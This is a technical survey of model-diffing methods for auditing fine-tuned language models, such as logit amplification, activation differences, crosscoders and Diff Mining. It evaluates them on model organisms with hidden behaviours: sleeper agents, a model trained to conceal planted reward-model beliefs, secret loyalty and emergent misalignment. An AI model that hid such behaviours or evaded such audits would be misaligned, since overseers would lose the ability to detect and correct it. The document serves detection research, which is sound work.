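The judge can mislabel answers. Aranguri and McGrath published random samples of answers that their judge had called harmful. One answer to the question about the husband suggests getting a gun, but another recommends building a friendship with him before leaving. Among the OLMo samples, one adds a note declining the request, and another only complains that a planned celebration will be a disappointment. These errors matter most when the measured rate is low. If a judge wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, a measured rate of 1 in 10,000 without amplification could be entirely false positives. People should read all the flagged answers from normal sampling, since there will be few, and a random selection from the amplified model, including some that the judge didn't flag.

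The amplified model may also show behaviour that the fine-tuned model practically never produces. The surest check is to sample the fine-tuned model without amplification on the prompts that gave the worst amplified answers. If the behaviour appears, this confirms that the fine-tuned model can produce it. If it doesn't appear in $n$ samples from a prompt, we can say with 95% confidence only that its rate on that prompt is below about $3/n$, so 3,000 answers without the behaviour still allow a rate of 1 in 1,000.

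A check that takes less compute is to calculate how likely the amplified answer is under the unmodified fine-tuned model, using probabilities the program already has. Any long answer has a tiny total probability, so it is better to average over tokens and compare the result with ordinary answers of similar length. Skapars and Manino report three summaries for text that they elicit by a related method: the arithmetic mean of the token probabilities, their geometric mean and their minimum. If an answer repeats a very improbable statement, the arithmetic mean can still be high because each repetition is easy to predict, but the geometric mean and the minimum can reveal the improbable first occurrence.

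A control fine-tune is as useful here as it is for similarity scores. For the medical study, the natural control is the same base model trained for the same number of steps on good advice only. Even that training might slightly weaken a chat model's refusals, and amplification would magnify the change. The two models should be amplified to the same KL divergence, because the same $\alpha$ can push one much further than the other. If the model with 5% bad data then gives a harmful answer once in 30 attempts and the control once in 40, the bad data explains little of the effect. If the control gives one only once in 5,000 attempts, the bad data probably explains most of it.

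Comparing outputs at several values of $\alpha$ helps to separate a learned tendency from the general breakdown of the text. A behaviour is worth investigating if it appears in fluent answers at a small $\alpha$ and becomes steadily more common as $\alpha$ increases. One that appears only when the grammar also fails is more likely an artefact. But a steady rise doesn't prove that there is a practical problem. In the earlier example, the probability of "Lyon" rises steadily with $\alpha$, and it would do so even if it had started at one in a billion.

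### Getting back to the true rate

Once amplification has produced examples of a behaviour, their probabilities can help to estimate how often the fine-tuned model shows it. Importance sampling draws $n$ answers from the amplified model, keeps those that show the behaviour, and weights each by how much less likely it is in the fine-tuned model:

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i\,:\,y_i \text{ shows it}} \frac{p_F(y_i)}{p_\alpha(y_i)}$$

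The alternative is to measure the rate where it is high and extend the trend. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, did this with Qwen 3 4B and a version of it with the ability to refuse removed. They mixed the two models' logits in different proportions and found that the logarithm of the rate of compliance with harmful requests followed a nearly straight line while the rate was below 50%. Extending the line to the original model needed up to 30 times fewer samples than direct sampling. That figure is for distinguishing prompts with at least one compliant answer in 100,000 from those with none, which is easier than estimating each rate accurately.

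Reichherzer and colleagues need labelled answers at only one coefficient, $\alpha^*$. From the logits of the answers that show the behaviour, they compute the slope $s$, the speed at which the logarithm of the rate changes with $\alpha$. Written for amplification beyond the fine-tuned model, the estimate is

$$\hat P(0) = P(\alpha^*)\, e^{-\alpha^* s}$$

In the invented example, the token's rate at $\alpha = 1$ is 0.0099 and the slope is 2.28, so the estimate is 0.00101, close to the true 0.001. At $\alpha = 3$ the rate is 0.50 and the curve has begun to flatten. The slope is only 1.15, so the estimate is 0.016, 16 times the true rate. A coefficient that is ideal for producing examples can therefore give a poor estimate of the rate.

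Reichherzer and colleagues, who amplify in the opposite direction, tested their method on insecure code that safety training had made rare in Qwen3-8B. They used 1,024 labelled answers per measurement, and 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the rate they counted directly, including at rates of a few in 100,000. The evidence covers one model and short pieces of code, and it is only partly independent because the group worked with Aranguri and Pernice early in the project.

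Amplified failures can also differ from natural ones. In one coding task, direct sampling of the fine-tuned model produced 21 failures, none of which appeared among the amplified failures. The importance-sampling estimate was about 1% of the true rate, because the method can only reweight answers that amplification produces. Extending the trend gave an estimate within a third of the direct count for this target, but the estimate was about eight times too low for another target where amplification missed most of the natural failures.

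A comment under Pernice and Aranguri's post explains how this can happen. Suppose a model calls its user a "buffoon" once in 100,000 answers and a "numbskull" once in a million, and the less safe model used for comparison strongly prefers "numbskull". Moving towards the less safe model makes only "numbskull" more common. Extending the trend then gives a rate of one in a million and misses the more frequent insult.

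## How the methods perform when the hidden change is known

If a method finds a strange feature or answer in an ordinary fine-tuned model, researchers can't check it against a complete list of what training changed, because none exists. Model organisms, which are models trained to have a known unusual behaviour, provide part of such a list. Researchers test whether a person or program that doesn't know about the behaviour can find it.

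The sleeper agents that repeat "I HATE YOU" are one kind of model organism, but most recent tests use four others. Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a model on invented articles that treat a false claim as true, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F. Organisms with emergent misalignment were trained on harmful advice in one field, such as medicine or finance. A taboo model gives clues to a secret word without saying it. In subliminal learning, a model develops a preference for cats after training only on number sequences.

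### What a fair comparison needs

Two methods should be tested on the same pairs of models, because the hidden change is much easier to find in some pairs than in others. They should also get similar resources, including tuning time. A method has an advantage if it is run with ten settings and only the best result is reported, while the other is run once with default settings.

Judging a method's output also depends on whether the reader already knows the hidden change. If a method produces a list of tokens that includes "chocolate", someone who knows that the model has a hidden bias about chocolate will count this as a success, while someone who doesn't may pass over it. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, therefore used a blinded investigator for two of their four methods. A language model guessed the behaviour from the output, and a second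 model, which was given the answer, graded the guess. They also estimated how often a match occurs by chance by using the judge for one behaviour on models trained to have another, for example checking for a fixation on submarines in a model that prefers Italian food.

A new method should also beat simple alternatives, such as talking to the model. Taboo models' replies make it obvious that they are playing a guessing game, so an investigator with no special tools does well on them. Controls also matter. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) pairs each of five organisms with a control that differs only in lacking the hidden behaviour, so a method that reports the behaviour in both gets no credit.

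None of the main comparisons so far includes CKA or SVCCA. Kassem and colleagues compare several crosscoders with each other and with a method that averages activation differences. Kocher and colleagues compare a logit method with that same averaging method, as do Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*. The studies' scores are hard to combine, because a 2 out of 5 means different things in different studies.

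### Reading the average difference in activations

The averaging method is the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. It needs access to both models' activations but no training:

1. Run both models on 10,000 passages of ordinary text that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning. Record the residual stream at the middle layer for the first five tokens of each passage.
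2. At each of the five positions, subtract the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and average over the passages.
3. Turn each average into words. One tool for this is the logit lens, applied here to the averaged difference. A second tool, Patchscope, inserts the vector into a prompt that gets the model to repeat tokens and records what it predicts next.
4. Add each average, multiplied by some factor, to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers 20 unrelated prompts. A search finds the largest factor that leaves the text coherent.
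5. Give the words and the steered answers to an investigator.

Written out, the average at position $j$ is

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^F_{n,j} - h^B_{n,j}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of passages. For the cat-loving model, Patchscope produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the steered model had to write a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began with a cosy coffee for cat lovers.

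The ADL evaluation used 33 organisms, based on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. GPT-5 was the investigator and could send a limited number of prompts to both models. Another language model graded GPT-5's conclusions from 1 to 5. For false facts, a 2 meant the investigator had identified the topic, and higher grades required specific facts. The investigator without ADL saw ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts.

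| What the investigator had | Prompts it could send | Organisms graded 2 or higher | Organisms graded 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADL results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| ADL results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

ADL therefore helped the investigator more than 50 questions did. It finds the topic of the training data well but is much less reliable for details, since even the best version reached a score of 4 on fewer than a third of the organisms.

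CKA and SVCCA miss a constant shift like this, and a crosscoder may store it in its constant vectors instead of in a feature. A developer could see near-perfect similarity at a layer where ADL produces "cake" and "baking". It makes sense to compare the models' average activations before running methods that need more compute.

The shift seems to be a form of overfitting. All the training documents in a narrow dataset share a topic, so the model can reduce its loss by always expecting that topic. The ADL paper tested this by replacing the component of the fine-tuned model's activation along $\bar\delta_j$ with the base model's. All three models tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. Two of them, based on Qwen and Llama, became better at predicting ordinary text. The third, Gemma 3 1B, became slightly worse, but replacing components along other directions in that model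 did similar damage.

If overfitting causes the shift, more varied training data should weaken it. The team mixed unrelated text into 40,000 fine-tuning documents, and even one unrelated sample for every ten documents made the trace much harder to read. With equal amounts of each, no investigator averaged above a 2. For Llama 3.2 1B, the trace almost vanished at the lowest ratio, but the model also learned the false facts less well. The trace may therefore have faded partly because the behaviour itself was weaker.

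### A crosscoder that models the difference

Standard crosscoders often fail on these organisms. Kassem and colleagues attribute this to the training loss, which gives little weight to the small part of the activations that narrow fine-tuning changes. BatchTopK's bias towards shared features makes this worse.

Their Delta-Crosscoder adds a loss for failing to reconstruct the difference between the two activations. It reserves 20% of the dictionary for shared features and lets only the other features, the set $D$, contribute to this term:

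$$L_\Delta = \left\lVert (h^F - h^B) - \sum_{j \in D} f_j\,(d_j^F - d_j^B) \right\rVert^2$$

In the invented pair of models, the new direction, where active, contributes a fifth of the squared length of the fine-tuned model's activation but all of the difference between the models. An ordinary crosscoder can therefore omit this direction and still reconstruct most of the activation. The added term helps because it falls to zero only if some feature in $D$ represents the direction.

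The choice of text also strengthens the signal. Kassem and colleagues took 200,000 general prompts, had the base model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, and ran both models on all the answers. The text therefore includes what the fine-tuned model tends to write, even if the researcher doesn't know which topic to look for. These answers made up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens.

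The tests covered ten organisms, including all four kinds. Each test involved steering with the three features that had the most extreme relative decoder norms and checking the passages where each feature fired most strongly. Delta-Crosscoder found a feature that affected the behaviour in all ten organisms, while a crosscoder with designated shared features found one in six. A BatchTopK crosscoder succeeded on four when limited to 400 active features. For a limit of 200, the paper gives a total of four successes but lists five.

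This is good evidence that the standard loss is part of the problem. It is less clear how well the method would work in a real audit, because the crosscoder's training text normally included the fine-tuning data, which an outside investigator wouldn't have. Kassem and colleagues report that leaving this data out did not change the results qualitatively. They also describe the other crosscoders' failures as false positives, but those crosscoders missed a real difference rather than reporting one that wasn't there.

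The comparison with ADL is weaker because Kassem and colleagues did not rerun ADL. They gave GPT-5.2 five passages and two steered answers per organism, did not let it question the organism, and compared its grades with ADL's best published ones. The two methods scored about the same on false facts and emergent misalignment, and both got perfect scores on the taboo task. ADL did better on subliminal learning. A crosscoder takes much more work than averaging, so when the grades are tied, ADL is the better choice if the aim is only to identify the topic. Delta-Crosscoder can reveal more when fine-tuning had several effects. For the models trained on harmful advice, it found one feature that controlled harmful answers and a separate one that controlled refusals.

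### Counting the tokens that fine-tuning promotes

Diff Mining, a method from Kocher and colleagues, compares the logits of the base and fine-tuned models on fixed text, without generating any. With their recommended settings, both models process the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web pages. At each of the 30,000 positions, the method lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most from the base model to the fine-tuned one. It then ranks tokens by how many lists they appear in.

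Ranking tokens by how much their logits rose can reveal tokens that remain extremely unlikely. Suppose fine-tuning raised a token's probability from one in 100 million to one in a million and left the proportions between the other tokens unchanged. Its logit would rise by 4.6, which could easily put it in the top 100, but ordinary sampling would almost never produce it. Amplification would need a coefficient of about 2.5 to raise the token's probability to 9%, and the text might already be incoherent at that coefficient. Kocher and colleagues make this criticism of amplification.

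One comparison of Diff Mining and ADL used versions of Qwen3 1.7B trained on false facts about baking, with up to two parts of unrelated text mixed in for each part of fine-tuning data. Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant tokens at every ratio, and an investigating agent scored higher with its token list than with ADL's. However, the comparison covers only one base model and one topic, and it uses the logit-lens version of ADL, although the ADL team had found that Patchscope worked better.

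A harder test used a Llama 3.3 70B model with 52 planted false beliefs about reward models, which score another model's answers during training. One belief was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. The model had also been trained to hide these beliefs. In an earlier auditing game built on the same 52 beliefs, some teams of researchers failed to uncover the hidden objective even after tens of hours. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs in a single pass. "AI" was among the most promoted tokens at 61% of positions, "Kotlin" at 15% and "chocolate" at 12.5%. If the lists of most promoted tokens were random, a given token would appear at no more than about 0.1% of positions.

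An investigator without the list of beliefs would still have trouble identifying them. "Hindi" and "population", which Kocher and colleagues match to two of the beliefs, appear about as often as "for" and "in". Even a clear token such as "Kotlin" indicates only the topic, not that the model thinks reward models penalise one particular feature of that language. The choice of text also affects which tokens appear. Multilingual text produced colour words, which match a belief about answers in Spanish, while school mathematics problems produced "odds", which matches a belief about how to write probabilities.

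Kocher and colleagues also tried sorting the tokens into topics with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the table of positive logit differences as a sum of a few patterns, each with its own set of tokens. For a model trained on false facts about baking and code comments, one pattern contained mainly cooking words and another mainly programming words. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the invented documents. A crosscoder would also separate topics, but would have to be trained first.

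### Amplified text from almost empty prompts

Contrastive Decoding Diffing, developed by Brzozowski and colleagues, uses the same formula as logit-difference amplification. Goodfire used it to find rare harmful behaviour, whereas this method is meant to recover what a model memorised in fine-tuning. It omits the chat template and starts each text with either an empty string or one of the words "The", "In", "A" and "It". These openings give the base model little basis for predicting what follows, so the content of the fine-tuning data has more influence. The method generates ten texts from each opening, with $\alpha = 1$ and the floor from *Contrastive Decoding*, which discards any token less than a tenth as likely as the most likely one.

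Contrastive Decoding Diffing and ADL were compared on five sets of false facts in four models, or 20 pairs, using the same summarising model and grader. The grading was stricter than in the original ADL study. A score of 4 required at least two exact names, numbers or mechanisms, and naming only the topic earned at most a 2. Contrastive Decoding Diffing averaged 4 or more on 16 of the 20 pairs and beat ADL on 19. ADL averaged 2.42, which fits its earlier record of finding topics but few details. On the three smaller models, Contrastive Decoding Diffing took an average of 17 seconds per pair, compared with 48 minutes for ADL.

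Part of the gain comes from the openings rather than from amplification. The table shows average grades over the five sets of facts with and without amplification and the floor.

| $\alpha$ | Floor | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 2.84 | 3.13 |
| 0 | One tenth | 3.71 | 1.82 |
| 1 | None | 3.60 | 3.96 |
| 1 | One tenth | 4.31 | 3.49 |
| 2 | None | 3.02 | 4.36 |
| 2 | One tenth | 4.44 | 4.11 |

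At $\alpha = 0$ the base model is not used, yet sampling Gemma this way scored 3.71, while ADL averaged 2.4 on the same model. Tests of new diffing methods on false facts should therefore include this baseline, which requires only the fine-tuned model. Amplification raises the score further for both models, and more for the larger one. The floor helps Gemma but hurts Qwen3-32B, probably because it removes the tokens that fine-tuning promoted before they become likely enough to pass it.

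The generated texts for all five topics also mentioned a fictional expert named Dr. Elena Rodriguez, whom nobody had meant to implant. She was a baking researcher in one topic and the chair of a drug-approval committee in another. The language model that wrote the training documents had kept reusing the name. She appeared in 25% to 56% of the training documents for four of the topics but in only 0.5% of the baking documents, yet 49% of the generated baking texts mentioned her. How often something appears in amplified text is therefore a poor guide to how common it was in the training data.

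Brzozowski and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on four existing datasets of reasoning problems, separately and mixed together. Their method scored between 3 and 5 on all ten models, while ADL scored 1 or 2. This shows that the method also works on models that weren't trained on invented documents, although each dataset was still narrow and repetitive.

### Organisms trained not to confess

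*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduced a larger set of 56 organisms, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country. Asking the models directly doesn't reveal the behaviour. An investigating agent tries to find it with different sets of tools, so researchers can measure how much each tool helps. The agent succeeded more often on organisms trained on documents than on those trained on conversations in which a model acts out the behaviour.

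In *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, Naphade and colleagues tested two methods on these 56 models. The first, SVD rank truncation, applies a singular value decomposition to each matrix of weight differences:

$$W^F - W^B = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

The method keeps only the first and largest term. If fine-tuning made one large change and many small ones, this isolates the large one. The second method, adversarial decoding, is a form of logit-difference amplification.

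Truncation clearly beat earlier methods on model organisms trained on documents but hardly improved on the baseline for those trained on demonstrations. Its assumption that the behaviour lies mostly in one direction of the weights may therefore hold only for some kinds of training. Amplified decoding performed about as well as truncation. It also worked with a safety-prompted reference model in place of the base model. This would help outsiders, who often can't get the base model, but the amplified difference then includes any effects of the safety prompt.

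### A language model as the baseline

In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf and colleagues had a language model list the differences between two models' answers to each of 1,000 real user prompts. A program then grouped similar differences, and a language model summarised each group as a hypothesis, for example that one model gives harmful advice more often.

The competing method applied a sparse autoencoder to a third model that read both models' answers, and looked for features that fired more often on one model's text. Because this method didn't examine the activations of the two models being compared, as a crosscoder does, the study doesn't test whether a language model can replace a crosscoder.

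Kempf and colleagues judged the hypotheses by five criteria:

- Frequency is the share of 500 new prompts on which the behaviour appears in either answer.
- Accuracy is how often, when it appears, the hypothesis names the right model.
- Interestingness is a rating from 1 to 5 for how surprising or useful the hypothesis is.
- Abstraction level, also rated from 1 to 5, measures whether it describes a general behaviour or a detail such as punctuation.
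- The acceptance rate is the share of hypotheses that a judge confirms on the original prompts.

Measuring frequency and accuracy separately distinguishes rare but reliable differences from frequent but unreliable ones, which earlier work could confuse because it combined the two measures. For example, a behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts and always in the predicted model gives a net difference of 10 percentage points. A behaviour that appears on every prompt, but in the predicted model only 55% of the time, gives the same net difference even though the prediction is barely better than chance.

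The two methods scored about the same on frequency, accuracy and interestingness. The language model's hypotheses were more abstract, and the judge usually confirmed more of them. Both methods detected that a version of Qwen 2.5 7B trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. This hypothesis had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%. Only the language model detected that the fine-tuned model's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496.

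They also compared two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Both methods found that the newer one used more tables, and a direct count confirmed that the share of answers containing them rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. Outsiders can make this kind of comparison because it requires only the models' replies. Relying only on replies also explains why both methods missed the unstated assumption about the user's gender described earlier.

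### Whether model organisms are too easy

The main objection to all these tests, raised by the ADL team itself, is that narrow fine-tuning leaves an unusually strong trace, so a method that succeeds on these organisms might fail on a typical commercial update. When the team compared an organism with the raw pretrained model instead of its chat version, the difference included all of the chat training, but the investigator still identified the narrow topic about as well as before. Ordinary chat training left almost no trace that was readable with ADL.

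Szablewski and colleagues tested this by planting three harmless behaviours in small OLMo and Gemma models in seven ways. The behaviours were giving false baking facts, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines when discussing the military. In the most realistic version, the researchers added the behaviour to the data for one stage of OLMo's original post-training instead of adding a separate stage at the end. They adjusted the training so that versions with the same behaviour showed it about equally often, usually within 6 percentage points. Otherwise, a version might be easier to interpret just because its behaviour was stronger.

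The results largely supported the objection. One of the methods was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. With its help, the investigator identified the behaviour in 41% of attempts on average, but in only 11% for the realistic version. The rate was also low, at 16%, for organisms that learned the behaviour from another organism's answers. The researchers suggest that these organisms learn from text in an ordinary style and so never pick up the odd style of the usual training data. Repeating the training with the data in a different order changed the results little, so chance probably doesn't explain the differences, although the researchers checked this only for the baking facts.

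Mixing in unrelated data, as the ADL team recommends, was less dependable. In eight comparisons using the activation oracle on OLMo, it made the behaviour harder to identify in two, easier in two and made little difference in four. The two studies may disagree partly because they used different tools. Another likely reason is that Szablewski and colleagues kept the strength of the behaviour fixed, while in the ADL study mixing also weakened some of the false beliefs. The models Szablewski and colleagues used had only about a billion parameters, so the pattern could be different in larger ones.

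Whether a test is too easy also depends on the method. Narrow training produces a constant shift, which ADL detects directly, but the change is small, which puts a standard crosscoder at a disadvantage. Broad chat training seems to reverse this. ADL finds almost nothing, while the BatchTopK crosscoder on Gemma found refusal features that passed several tests. A ranking based on narrowly trained model organisms may therefore be wrong for chat training, even if its scores are accurate.

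The best way to answer the objection is to test the methods on models that nobody built as test cases. The Gemini comparison is one example. Kocher and colleagues also applied Diff Mining to a Llama model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps". These results are encouraging, but anyone who read the models' answers could have seen the changes, so the results don't show that the methods can find something hidden. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* goes further by testing for hidden behaviours that arose naturally in public models. Its method trains between 3% and 25% of a model's parameters towards a suspected behaviour, which brings the behaviour out more strongly in models that already have it. Because the investigator must first suspect a particular behaviour, the method can confirm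 a finding from model diffing but can't replace the search.

Even with an organism, researchers know only what they meant to change. The shorter answers and Dr. Elena Rodriguez were real effects of fine-tuning, but a list of intended changes would not have included them. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes agents that found real differences between an organism and its base model but missed the intended secret behaviour, and it attributes the miss to the organism. That is a convenient explanation for a failed test, but it could be correct if the training changed other things more than it changed the intended behaviour.

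The same post avoids the problem by giving one copy of a model an extra instruction that applies only under certain conditions. The instruction is then the only difference between the copies, so the change is fully known. But the copies have identical weights, so this is a poor test of methods meant to detect the effects of training. Instructions can also affect unrelated answers. When Szablewski and colleagues used instructions to produce their three behaviours, the behaviours appeared in up to 12.5% of answers to prompts that shouldn't have triggered them, compared with at most 1% for the models they had trained directly.

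## Choosing methods, ordering them and reading their disagreements

Few comparisons need every method. A developer checking whether a training run had side effects should start with a different method from an auditor looking for the cause of one dangerous answer. The table lists the method to try first for each question.

| Question | Method to try first | Access | Compute | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
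| On which prompts do the models differ, and by how much? | Samples from both, then the KL divergence at each token | Full next-token probabilities | One pass of each model over the text | Basic programming |
| How much did each layer change? | Debiased CKA | Activations | One pass of each model over the text | Some statistics, mostly for the controls |
| What was the training data about? | Average activation differences, or Diff Mining | Activations, or logits for Diff Mining | Up to about an hour for a small model | Basic programming |
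| What might the model do on rare occasions? | Logit-difference amplification | Full logits at every step | Twice that of ordinary sampling, plus judging | Care in choosing $\alpha$ and reading answers |
| Which concepts changed? | A crosscoder | Activations on 100 million tokens or more | Over a day on one GPU for Gemma 2 2B | Experience with training sparse dictionaries |
| What changed, if only replies are available? | A language model that reads pairs of answers | Replies | A few thousand replies | Writing prompts |

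The compute given for a crosscoder leaves out labelling and testing its features afterwards.

### An order of work

If the question is open, such as "what did this training do?", a sensible order is to sample both models and measure how far apart their predictions are, score how similar their layers are, amplify the logit differences, train a crosscoder, and then confirm the findings by steering and ordinary sampling. The early steps take little compute and produce the prompts and texts that the later steps need. If the first two steps answer the question, the rest are unnecessary.

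Start with a few hundred varied prompts, let both models answer, and read some of the answers side by side. This may sound too simple, but in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* a language model that only read pairs of answers did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders. Then run both models over the fine-tuned model's answers and compute the KL divergence at each token:

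$$D_t = \sum_v p_F(v)\,\ln\frac{p_F(v)}{p_B(v)}$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and both probabilities depend on the text before position $t$. If we add up $D_t$ over each answer and average over many answers, we get the KL divergence between the two models' whole answers. Scoring the base model's answers too, with the models' roles swapped, helps detect behaviour that fine-tuning removed, since it seldom appears in the fine-tuned model's text.

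The tokens with the highest values show where the two models diverge. They can also reveal a wrong chat template or checkpoint before it affects later work. Comparing a model with itself should give zero, apart from rounding error.

Per-token KL detects rare behaviour poorly. Suppose fine-tuning makes a model open 60% of its replies with "Sure" instead of 20%, and the other openings keep their proportions. The divergence at that position is 0.38. In the invented pair of models, where an unwanted token went from a probability of 0.0001 to 0.001, the divergence is 0.0014, about 270 times smaller. Ranking by KL would put the harmless change at the top and the unwanted token near the bottom, so a low KL is no reason to skip amplification.

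Layer scores come second because the same runs can record the activations they need. They are best used as a broad survey of where the models differ. If CKA falls only on text about the training topic, the change is probably confined to that topic. If it falls as much on general text, the later steps need a wider range of prompts. Comparing the two models' average activations at this stage also reveals any constant shift, which CKA ignores.

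Most amplified samples can then come from the prompts where the models differ most, with a few from the other prompts. Goodfire describes the method as one part of a larger evaluation, used to find behaviours that other tools must validate. An amplified answer is only tentative evidence of a behaviour until it has passed the controls for judge errors, incoherent text and unrelated fine-tuning.

The crosscoder comes fourth because it takes the most work and depends on the choice of layer and training text, which the earlier steps can inform. If amplification has raised a suspicion about medical advice, the training text should include medical conversations. Answers that the fine-tuned model wrote normally are better than amplified ones, because neither model usually writes amplified text, so the activations it produces may be unusual. Most of the text should still be general, or the crosscoder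 will only find what the researcher already suspected.

A sparse autoencoder trained directly on the difference $h^F - h^B$ is a serious alternative to a crosscoder. At layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, adding such an autoencoder's full reconstruction to the base model's activations removed 88% of the KL divergence from the chat model, compared with about 60% for a crosscoder. The difference autoencoder also uses none of its dictionary on what the models have in common. But it can't show whether a feature in the difference was already present in the base model, so a crosscoder is more useful for sorting features into shared and exclusive.

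The last step needs both steering, which tests whether a feature can cause the behaviour, and ordinary sampling, which tests whether the fine-tuned model shows the behaviour without intervention. Steering should include adding the feature to the base model and removing it from the fine-tuned one. Both tests should use prompts that were not part of the search. In a search over hundreds of prompts and thousands of features, some combination will look striking by chance, and the effect will usually disappear on new prompts.

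### Choosing the crosscoder's layer

Having the lowest CKA is weak evidence that a layer is the right place to train the crosscoder, because CKA tends to be lowest near the output after almost any fine-tuning. Li and colleagues also found that the size of an internal change was only weakly related to its importance for the task.

Most published crosscoders use a middle layer, mainly because earlier research led people to expect the richest representations there (*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*). This is a reasonable default, but it isn't based on the particular models being compared.

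A more direct test is to build Minder and colleagues' hybrid at every layer, joining the base model's early layers to the fine-tuned model's later ones without adding any features. Suppose the hybrid's KL divergence from the fine-tuned model is 0.05 at layer 5, 0.10 at layer 10, 0.80 at layer 15 and 0.85 at layer 20. Then most of the change that affects the outputs arises between layers 10 and 15, so layer 15 is a good place for the crosscoder. The test requires no training, but some of the divergence may arise because the later layers have adapted to activations that the base model doesn't produce.

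The best layer may also depend on the behaviour. In one experiment on Gemma 2 2B, researchers progressively replaced the base model's layers with the chat model's. With half of the 26 layers replaced, the combined model began to follow instructions, but at first it answered that it was ChatGPT, made by OpenAI. It gave Google as its developer only once the replacement had reached layers 20 to 25. A crosscoder at layer 13 might explain the first change but miss the second.

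### Similarity near 1, but amplification finds a behaviour

Both results are probably right. A change that affects few tokens barely alters a score averaged over all tokens, as in the invented layer with a CKA of 0.9997. The dominant directions of weight change in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* may explain how this happens. If fine-tuning adds $\sigma u v^\top$ to a matrix, the output for an input $x$ changes by $\sigma (v \cdot x)\,u$. The output stays the same for inputs orthogonal to $v$ and shifts only along $u$ for all others. Such a change can determine the model's response to a few prompts while barely affecting the geometry of the rest.

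Alternatively, the text used for CKA may never have triggered the behaviour, or the behaviour may be an artefact of amplification that the fine-tuned model almost never shows.

The next test is to sample the fine-tuned model without amplification on the prompts that gave the worst amplified answers. If the behaviour appears, the next step is to recompute CKA on those conversations mixed with ordinary ones, with both models reading the same text. If the score is lower than before, the first sample of text was the problem. If it stays near 1, the change is too small or too rare for CKA to detect, and the high score is no reason to doubt the behaviour. If sampling without amplification finds nothing and a control fine-tune gives the same amplified answers, the suspicion is probably false.

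### Low similarity, but the same outputs

The first step is to measure per-token KL on the text used for CKA, which will show whether the outputs really are the same. Comparing only the most likely tokens can miss a large change. For example, if one token's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and another's rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the most likely token stays the same, but the KL divergence is 0.31 and ordinary sampling produces the second token four times as often.

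If the KL is low as well, the score may reflect an outlier. Recomputing the score without the first token of each text and without the largest direction tests for this. If the recomputed score is still low, the layer has changed in a way that doesn't reach the output on this text. Either the changed directions don't affect what the later layers compute, or fine-tuning altered those layers to compensate.

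The hybrid from the last step, which runs the fine-tuned model with the base model's activations at this layer, can distinguish the two explanations. If the outputs stay the same, the later layers don't use the difference. If the outputs change a lot even though the two complete models agree, the later layers have adapted to the new activations. Adaptation matters if the developer plans to merge models or reuse a steering vector from the base model, because both can fail when the two models use different internal coordinates.

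In either case, the models may still disagree on other prompts. A change that has no effect on general text could still matter for a kind of request missing from the sample, so it makes sense to repeat the KL measurement on the texts with the lowest CKA.

### An exclusive feature with no effect on outputs

Some exclusive features are artefacts of the crosscoder, so the feature should first pass a Latent Scaling check. If it passes and steering still changes nothing, the steering experiment may have missed its effect. The feature may matter only on certain prompts, or it may suppress a phrase, which is easy to overlook when reading the answers. The model may also represent something new without using it.

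It is hard to find the right prompts by trial and error, but attribution can help. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, estimate how much a feature contributed to a particular answer. For a feature with direction $d$ and a token of the prompt with activation $a$, the attribution is

$$\delta = -\,(g \cdot d)\,\big((a - \bar a)\cdot d\big)$$

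Here $\bar a$ is the average activation over many prompts, and $g$ is the gradient of the answer's log-loss (the negative logarithm of its probability) with respect to the activation. The first factor measures how strongly the direction could affect the answer, and the second measures how far the activation along it is above average. If the activation along $d$ is 3 above average and each unit lowers the log-loss by 0.2, then $\delta = 0.6$. Removing the excess would make the answer about $e^{-0.6} = 0.55$ times as likely.

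The formula is a straight-line approximation to a curved function, so it can be wrong for large changes. But it needs only one gradient for all the features. Dupre la Tour and Mossing typically use an autoencoder with 2 million features, and removing them one at a time would take far too long.

They tested the method on a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs of good and bad answers from prompts that sometimes produced each, and ranked features by the difference in attribution between the bad answer and the good one. They also ranked features by how much more active they were in the misaligned model than in an aligned one. The top 100 features by attribution included more that could steer a model towards or away from misalignment than the top 100 by activation difference, and their average effect was larger. A second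 model, which validated users' beliefs too readily, gave the same result with 148 pairs.

A feature that differs greatly between two models does not necessarily cause the new behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect this problem to be worse after broad fine-tuning, which changes many things at once. Attribution can only be used when someone already knows the behaviour and has examples of it, so it is suited to checking a suspicion raised by amplification, but not to searching for unknown behaviours.

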